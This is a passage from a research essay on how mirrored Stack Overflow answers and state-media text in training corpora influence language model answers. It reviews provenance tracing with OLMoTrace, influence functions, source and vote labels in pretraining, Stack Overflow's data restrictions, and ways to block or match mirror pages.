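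They counted two documents as a match if their five-word sequences had a similarity of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is much lower than the usual threshold for deduplication because web pages can add adverts and menus to a copied article. People who checked the matches generally suspected copying.

The search found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64 percent of the total. That is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent.

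Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. If copied answers have spread in a similar way, a search limited to known mirror domains would miss most of them. The comparison is rough because Chinese officials repeat standard phrases in many settings, so some of the matches may not be republished articles.

### Whether state media changes a model's answers

Waight and colleagues also tested how this text affects a model. They took the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose training data contained very little Chinese, and continued pretraining three separate copies of it. One was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news about similar topics from the same years, and the third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three then had the same instruction tuning in English.

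GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model not trained on the extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, each version would give the answer more favourable to the Chinese government about half the time. The version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles did so almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy, while the one trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages called it an autocratic state.

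I find this the most convincing of the state media experiments, because the three versions differed only in the text they trained on. But 6,400 articles with a consistent message are far more text than twenty copies of one answer. The model also trained on them at the end of its pretraining, when text probably has more effect than it does earlier, as the researchers warn.

Nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model this way, so the researchers looked for indirect signs. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine assistants couldn't tell which language each had come from. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. On other questions, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

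They also gave several commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the models trained on the wording, but it doesn't show which site the wording came from.

The pattern also appears outside China and in newer models. In countries with less press freedom, commercial models gave more pro-government answers in the local language than in English. This comparison covered 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their borders. Messing, a co-author of the paper, later repeated the main tests on newer models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, and the newer models completed more of the state media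 phrases. Good Authority, a political science site, reported the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

A correlation across countries could have other causes. For example, people who live under a strict government may write about it more kindly without copying any official text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their findings has other possible explanations, and they base their conclusion on the combined findings.

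Li and colleagues tested the effect of putting state media in a model's prompt instead of its training data. They asked four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, and supplied related articles. Adding state media made the English answers agree less with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons and more in 2.

### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

In most of this work, someone had to suspect a particular text first. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, instead starts with a model's reply and searches the model's training data for the same wording. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For OLMo 2 32B, which preceded Olmo 3, that data contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

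Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find matches. The program looks for the longest passages in the reply that also appear word for word in the training data. A passage can't continue past a full stop or line break, and it can't start or end in the middle of a word.
2. Keep the most unusual ones. The program multiplies the frequencies of all the tokens in a passage. A low result means that the passage is long or contains rare words. The program keeps one passage for every 20 tokens in the reply, which is 23 for an average reply of 458 tokens.
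3. Fetch documents. For each passage, the program retrieves up to ten documents that contain it. If there are more, it picks ten at random.
4. Merge results. Overlapping passages become one, as do excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents. Those whose vocabulary best fits the user's question and the reply come first.

The first step uses a suffix array, the same kind of alphabetical index that the Olmo 3 team used to find repeated passages. For each position in the reply, the program looks up where the rest of the reply would fall in the index. One of the two entries next to that place begins with the longest match for that text. The program needs only one such lookup per position in each part of the index, so a typical search takes about 4.5 seconds.

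OLMoTrace shows the user the reply with the matching passages highlighted, next to a list of the documents they match. Each entry shows 80 tokens around the match and can expand to 500. For most crawled pages, it also shows the web address. GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

### What a word-for-word search misses

If an OLMo model repeated a sentence from the certificate answer, OLMoTrace could lead a user to a page that contains it. But if the training data had the original page and 15 mirrors, the program would show ten of the 16 at random, with a 38 percent chance of leaving out the one with the warning. If deduplication had already removed the original, the user could find only mirrors, perhaps with an invented author.

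Code is harder to trace than prose. In a line such as `requests.get(url, verify=False)`, OLMoTrace would probably treat the dot after `requests` as a full stop and cut the passage short. The remaining text may be too common to be among the 23 passages it keeps.

A model can also rename variables and functions in code without changing what the code does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary tests of OLMoTrace on code altered this way. OLMoTrace did better than another tracing method on fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the other method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many unrelated documents share.

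OLMoTrace looks for exact matches in the training data, so rewording a sentence can also hide its source. Translation leaves almost no matching text, so OLMoTrace couldn't connect an English reply to a French mirror even if the model had learned the advice there.

The matches OLMoTrace does find may be in the least important part of a reply. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used it on OLMo 2 32B's answers to moral questions in several languages. About 86 percent of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and only about 1 percent in its decision. Decisions are probably short, which would explain some of this. Still, a trace of the certificate advice could match a harmless explanation of what certificates are but not the line that switches off the check.

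A match between a reply and a page doesn't prove that the page influenced the reply, as Liu and colleagues warn. If a sentence appears on a hundred pages, the model might have written it without any one of them. It could also have put together an ordinary sentence that happens to be on some page. A page can also influence a reply without sharing any wording with it. For example, the model trained on false posts about bushfire arrests sometimes gave numbers that weren't in the posts.

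### What influence estimates add

To know whether a page influenced an answer, we'd have to know what the model would have output if it hadn't been trained on that page. Influence functions estimate this without retraining the model. They use gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect its predictions of a text. If changes that improve the model's predictions of a mirrored page also improve its predictions of a bad answer, the page probably made that answer more likely.

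The effect of removing one page is approximately

change in loss = (1/n) × g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(page).

The loss rises as the model gives the answer a lower probability, n is the number of training documents, and each g is a gradient of the loss. H is a table of how the parameters' effects on the loss depend on one another. A positive result means removing the page would make the bad answer less likely.

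Influence functions require too much computation to apply exactly to large models. For a model with 32 billion parameters, each gradient has 32 billion numbers, and H has 32 billion rows and as many columns. Nobody could store a table that size, so practical methods approximate it, but they would still need to process billions of training documents. Liu and colleagues considered influence functions unworkable for trillions of tokens, so OLMoTrace looks for matching words instead.

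An option that takes less computation is to find a few dozen candidate pages with a text search and estimate the influence of only those. This could help decide which of several matching pages had the most effect, but it would leave out any page the search missed.

Researchers also need a way to check the estimates. *TRAK* (2023), which presents a method for larger models, tests it on "fact tracing", the task of finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. Researchers train a model further on a set of short texts, select the facts it gets right only afterwards, and see whether the method can identify the texts it learned them from. They can't check estimates this way for a model trained on the whole web, because nobody knows in advance which texts it learned a fact from.

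### An audit for answer mirrors

The most direct check is to train one model with the mirrored pages and another without them. Nobody appears to have done this, but the studies of state media suggest how it could work.

Researchers would first choose about 1,000 Stack Overflow answers that experts agree are wrong. A low score wouldn't be enough to identify them, because votes are unreliable on subjects like security. The answers should have unusual wording or code, so the certificate fix wouldn't qualify. Many should come from obscure questions, where a few copies are likely to matter most.

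The researchers would next need to find every copy in an open corpus such as Olmo 3's. A search for known mirror domains would find the easy ones. A search by wording, with a low threshold like the one Waight and colleagues used, would find copies on other sites. Unusual code could help identify translations. This step alone would give the researchers the first count of mirrored answers in a training corpus, and they could also record how many copies still had their comments.

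They would then split the answers at random into two halves and train two models, each on data that leaves out the mirrored copies of a different half. Both training sets would keep any original Stack Overflow pages. The researchers would replace the missing copies with other question-and-answer pages of similar length to keep the amount of text equal. Two training runs would be enough to test all 1,000 answers, because for each answer, one model would have trained on the copies and the other would not.

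Finally, they would reword each question, ask both models, and count the wrong answers. The people counting shouldn't know which model wrote which reply, and they should judge the meaning rather than the exact wording.

Testing many answers at once would make small effects visible. Suppose the models repeat 10 percent of the wrong answers without the copies and 15 percent with them. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 percentage points, so the 5-point gap would be clear. With 100 answers, it is about 4.7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

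The main obstacle is the cost of training two large models from scratch. Training a finished Olmo 3 model further would be much cheaper, but that model may already have learned from the mirrors, and leaving them out of later training wouldn't undo this. Training small models on part of the corpus is more realistic. But if the researchers kept every mirrored copy while shrinking everything else, the mirrors would make up a larger share of the text than in the full corpus, and the experiment could exaggerate their effect.

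If the two models repeated the wrong answers equally often, the researchers would still have to check whether other pages contained the same advice before concluding that the mirrors did no harm.

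## Keeping votes and source labels in the training data

Stack Exchange publishes readers' votes as data, so developers can include them in a corpus without extracting them from web pages. Developers can also put the name of the source site in front of each document, which can change how much a model learns from that document. Both methods keep some of the provenance that crawling and cleaning normally lose, but neither can identify a copied answer by itself.

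### What Stack Exchange's data export contains

The export is a set of files with the public content of each site in the network. Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange CC data now hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014) lists posts, users, votes, comments, edit history and links between posts. According to the field list in MotherDuck's *StackOverflow Data*, each post has a score, a creation date, a view count and a field for the accepted answer, and each comment has its own score and date. The export therefore contains nearly all of an answer's voting context, although it probably omits comments deleted before the release.

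*Reconstructing and Analyzing the Evolution of Stack Overflow Posts* describes how researchers used each post's edit history to rebuild its successive versions. A developer could use those versions to recognise a mirror's copy from 2019, even if somebody had since corrected the original answer.

### Selecting answers by score

The developers of The Pile, the corpus that the medical experiment altered, used the votes in the export to filter answers in 2020. They kept at most three answers per question, each with at least three upvotes, and left out the scores and comments. This rule would have discarded the certificate answer, which has a score of minus three. But insecure answers about secure connections had an average score of 18 in the study by Fischer, Wang and colleagues. The Pile's rule would keep many of those answers and drop the comments that warned about them, as a mirror site does.

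A minimum score also removes good answers to obscure questions, because few people vote on them. A corpus that combines selected answers with crawled pages could lose a correct answer with one upvote and keep a mirror's copy of a wrong one, because the minimum doesn't apply to mirrors. This is a serious drawback, since bad copies probably do the most harm on obscure questions. Among the answers that pass, the model cannot distinguish a score of 3 from a score of 300.

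*The Common Pile* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, keeps more of the context. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues put each question in one document with its answers and all the comments. The accepted answer comes first, and the others follow in order of votes. The documents omit the scores, but a comment warning about an answer still appears below it, as in K2-V2's rebuilt discussions.

Votes can also teach a model which of two answers people prefer. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues trained models to compare answers to the same Stack Exchange question. They gave each answer a value of

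log₂(1 + upvotes),

rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. Answers with a negative score got −1. An accepted answer with 15 upvotes would get 5 and the certificate answer −1, so the model would learn to prefer the accepted one. This training, together with similar comparisons from Reddit and Wikipedia, helped the models learn from smaller sets of human judgements later.

The method uses low-scoring answers as examples of what readers disliked, whereas The Pile's rule discards them. But it also passes on the voters' mistakes. It would give a 4 to an insecure answer with the average score of 18, and a 3 to a secure answer with the average score of 7. Typical scores were closer together than these averages, so comparing answers about certificates might teach the model very little, or the wrong thing.

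### Experiments with source labels

Votes are available only for sites that publish them, but Common Crawl records the address of every page. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a simple label could help a model learn from a corpus that was mostly junk. They trained small models on invented biographies. One eighth of the text was about people who each appeared 100 times. The rest came from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared.

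The junk reduced the models' capacity for useful facts by up to a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token in front of every useful biography, with no explanation of what it meant, the reduction shrank to a factor of two. With 300 appearances per person, models trained on the labelled data stored as much as models trained on 100 appearances without junk.

Labelling the junk would also work, but Allen-Zhu and Li point out that this is hard because junk comes from many sites. For the same reason, Stack Overflow is easier to label than every mirror of it. The experiment is only a partial guide to mirrors, though, because its junk was about unrelated people, while a bad answer on a mirror competes with good answers to the same question.

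In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested how a language model treats sources that are wrong. They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and gave a 2.8-billion-parameter model statements about who each alias was. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which served as tags for reliable and unreliable sources. Statements with the reliable tag agreed with a separate set of questions and answers, while those with the unreliable tag contradicted it. For example, if a statement with the reliable tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

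The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, this time without any questions. Afterwards it answered questions about those aliases better if the statement had carried the reliable tag, so it had learned the tags' reliability from ordinary training. The effect was small but consistent across 20 runs, and stronger in larger models.

However, when most but not all statements with the reliable tag were true, the model learned the false ones better than true statements with the unreliable tag. If real labels work the same way, a model could learn a bad Stack Overflow answer more readily because of the site's good record. The researchers used only artificial data, though, and they call for tests on the text that real models train on.

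Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their method, MeCo, puts the site's name, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each document for the first 90 percent of training. The label is part of the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. The last 10 percent of training uses no labels, so that the model also works when users don't supply one.

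A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 percent without labels. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to match it. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 percent. Training without labels on either better-selected pages or more text achieved most of that gain, raising the score to 37.8 percent.

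Gao and colleagues also replaced each site's name with a random string, which worked just as well on average. The labels therefore seem to help by grouping documents from the same site, even when the name itself is meaningless. Keeping only the names of the most common sites worked less well, so labels on less common sites matter too.

Later studies tried other kinds of label:

- Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, had a small language model label each page's type of source, its style and how quickly its content goes out of date. A model trained with these labels scored 36.6 percent on TruthfulQA, and 40.4 percent when the prompt also carried a suitable label. Leaving out the source type lowered the average across benchmarks by only 0.05 points, so it contributed little on its own.
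- Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, labelled news articles with their address, country and continent, then asked questions whose answer depends on the country. Each question had different correct answers in two countries. With the same country labels in the prompts, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on labelled articles shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1 percent of cases, compared with 21.4 percent for one trained without labels. For 1-billion-parameter models the figures were 7.8 and 6.0 percent.
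- *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers put the content type, language, subject and source in front of each training example. The method is therefore practical well beyond small experiments.

*MAPLE* comes closest to the problem of competing answers, but both of the answers it used were true somewhere. None of these studies tested whether labels protect a model from copied advice that is simply wrong.

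### Why a copied answer gets the wrong label

A source label names the site that hosts a page. The certificate answer would appear in the training data under 21 labels, one for Stack Overflow and one for each of the twenty mirrors. The labels could make the copies look even more independent than they do without labels.

The model might not learn to distrust the mirrors either. A mirror that copies most of Stack Overflow also copies its sound answers, so its record would be nearly as good as the original's. A mirror on a lapsed church domain could also have a record from the church's own pages. A new mirror has no record, but the model may not distrust it for that. In one test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the model learned surprisingly well from statements with a tag it had never seen, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

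A site's name can influence a model even if the site has no track record. Putting the invented address "factquizmaster.com" in a prompt helped MeCo models answer common-knowledge questions. That test used prompts rather than training labels, but a mirror site with an expert-sounding address might gain some undeserved trust in the same way.

A single rating for each source would be too general even if the record behind it were perfect, because a source's credibility depends on the claim. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites research that identified this as a central weakness of such ratings. Stack Overflow, for example, may deserve trust on why a program crashes but much less on certificates.

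Labels like *KoCo*'s describe the page as well as its address, so they might give the original and its mirrors the same description, perhaps a community discussion about software. A shared description would avoid the false variety of 21 names, and it would also give the model no basis for treating the copies differently.

*DebugLM* (2026) uses labels to train a model to name the dataset behind its answer. It labels whole datasets because labelling every training example would take too much computation. If the crawl were labelled as one dataset, the model could at best name the crawl, but not the mirror or the person who wrote the original answer.

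A more useful label would describe the *original* answer, including its score. Unlike a comment below the answer, a label in front of it could affect how the model learns the answer. A developer could then put a high score in front of the model's own replies. Gao and colleagues describe earlier work that did this with scores from a model of human preferences and produced text that people liked better.

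The score should probably be fairly fine-grained. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, put educational-quality scores in front of web pages. Three-level scores didn't speed up training, but scores at least ten times finer did. With the finer scores, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens matched the benchmark results of training on 100 billion unlabelled tokens. Vote scores have a wide range, so they may be fine enough, but the study's scores came from a classifier and its benchmarks didn't test for bad advice.

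The researchers also tried putting the label after the document, so that the model had to predict it. The three-level score worked better in that position. Putting votes after an answer would train the model to predict how readers judged it.

Labelling an answer as bad may not stop a model from learning it. The warnings that Slocum and colleagues put on false documents had little or no effect on models' belief in plausible claims. But every document about a claim had the same warning, whereas vote scores would differ between good and bad answers to the same question. That difference might teach a model what the scores mean, though nobody appears to have tested this.

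### How Stack Overflow has restricted access

Developers have had a harder time getting recent votes and comments since 2023. In April of that year, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said that AI companies should pay for community content, as *The data dump diversion* (2023) recounts. The company also stopped uploading its data export for a while, then resumed in June.

In 2024 Stack Overflow announced partnerships with Google and OpenAI. Some users tried to delete their posts in protest, and the company suspended their accounts. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reported that Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, put their number in the "low hundreds".

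In July 2024, the company stopped releasing the export through the Internet Archive. heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* explains that people now have to log in and confirm that they won't use the export in projects that train a large language model. One user objected that the Creative Commons licence forbids such extra conditions. It's unclear whether a developer could still use the export only to find and delete mirror pages, but the April 2024 release doesn't have this condition.

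Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) describes further limits, including robots.txt blocks, caps on how fast visitors can collect pages, and restricted access to archives. Paid licences work like subscriptions, and a company whose access ends must retrain its models without the data. Paying companies can also get the content in a filtered form, so they may be training on votes and comments that open corpora lack, though outsiders can't check this.

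Volunteers still upload the export to public sites. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) says that the company began adding watermarks or false data with the June 2025 release, but that the uploaders had found none in the December release when they posted it. In a comment on *Timeline for Fabricated data in posts.xml for multiple/all data dumps*, a discussion page preserved on a mirror, an anonymous user who compared files from several of the smaller sites reported added posts but no changes to existing ones. This weak evidence suggests that developers should filter the newer files or use an older release. Another volunteer copy, *Stack Exchange data dump*, contains posts up to March 2026.

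### Whether crawlers will find only the copies

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so if Stack Overflow blocks its crawler and the mirrors don't, new crawls could contain the copies without the originals. This is a conjecture, since Stack Overflow's 2024 post doesn't name the crawlers it blocks and nobody appears to have compared the original sites with the mirrors over time.

There is some indirect support for this. Government-controlled outlets, for example, gained share among FineWeb's state media pages as other publishers blocked crawlers. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites research showing that site owners are more likely to withhold valuable content. Mirrors earn money from search visitors, so they have less reason to block crawlers, although a mirror can allow Google's crawler and still block others.

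Deduplication could make the problem worse even for old answers, because Olmo 3 keeps the most recently crawled copy, which would favour mirrors that crawlers can still reach.

However, limits on scraping may also stop mirrors, since they too have to get their answers from somewhere. Mirrors also have much less new material to copy. Programmers asked 1,304 questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, compared with 207,000 in March 2014, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026). Most of the site's answers date from before the restrictions, so older crawls and exports already contain them.

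Old answers still need corrections, and fewer people may be around to make them. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow: 'Reports of Our Death are Greatly Exaggerated'* (2026) quotes a company post about Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, in which 64 percent of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions. In the same post, the company says the site's content still helps train and improve models.

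A researcher could test the conjecture with Common Crawl's public index. For each crawl since 2020, they would count the pages from stackoverflow.com and from the 231 mirror domains on the blocklists. A fall in Stack Overflow's share after 2023 would support the conjecture. If both groups shrank together, the restrictions might have reduced the mirrors' pages as much as Stack Overflow's.

### Blocking, matching or labelling

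A developer who wants to deal with mirrors has three practical options:

| Remedy | Cost | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block listed mirrors | Almost nothing | Every page on the listed domains, including translations | Unlisted mirrors |
| Match crawled pages against the export | A search through the whole corpus | Copies on any site, if the wording is close | Most translations, reworded answers and very short fixes |
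| Label pages with their site | Almost nothing | Every page with a known address | The fact that a page is a copy |

Blocking mirror sites is the obvious first step, but blocklists may name only a small fraction of them. Blocking can also remove harmless pages from domains that have changed hands. If the corpus excludes Stack Overflow itself, blocking the mirrors leaves it without Stack Overflow's answers.

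Adding labels takes little computation only if the labels use existing information. Gao and colleagues had a language model write a short topic for each document, which took about 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time, roughly as much as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model.

Matching takes more work than blocking, but it can bring back the votes and comments. The developer should compare individual answers with crawled pages, because comparing whole pages misses mirrors that show one answer at a time. Let A be the set of five-word sequences in a Stack Overflow answer and D the set in a crawled page. The share of the answer that the page contains is

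c = |A ∩ D| / |A|.

Suppose a mirror copies an answer that has 100 sequences and adds 400 of its own. MinHash's similarity measure gives 100/500, or 0.2, which is far too low for a match. But c is 1, because the page contains the whole answer. The December 2025 export is only 91.6 gigabytes compressed, so it is easy to store. Most of the computation would go into searching billions of crawled pages, which developers already do when they remove duplicates.

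The developer would also have to decide what to do with each match. Suppose matching finds 17 of the twenty mirrors of the certificate answer, and the corpus includes the original discussion. Deleting the matches would leave four copies of the fix and one warning, instead of 21 copies and one warning. Replacing each match with the full discussion would raise the number of warnings to 18, but the model would still train on all 21 copies of the dangerous line. It seems safer to delete the matches and, if the original discussion is missing, add it from the export.

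Fabricated posts in the newer exports would do little harm to matching, since they are unlikely to match anything on the web. They would do more harm if a developer added whole discussions from the exports to the corpus.

Blocking and matching work well together because the blocklists include many of the translated sites that matching would miss. Nobody appears to have built a system that combines them and measured how many mirrors it finds.

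Matching copied answers to the export can restore only the judgements readers made. For security questions, the developer should keep the comments as well as the score. Many obscure answers have neither votes nor comments, so the export can show who wrote them and when, but not whether they were right.
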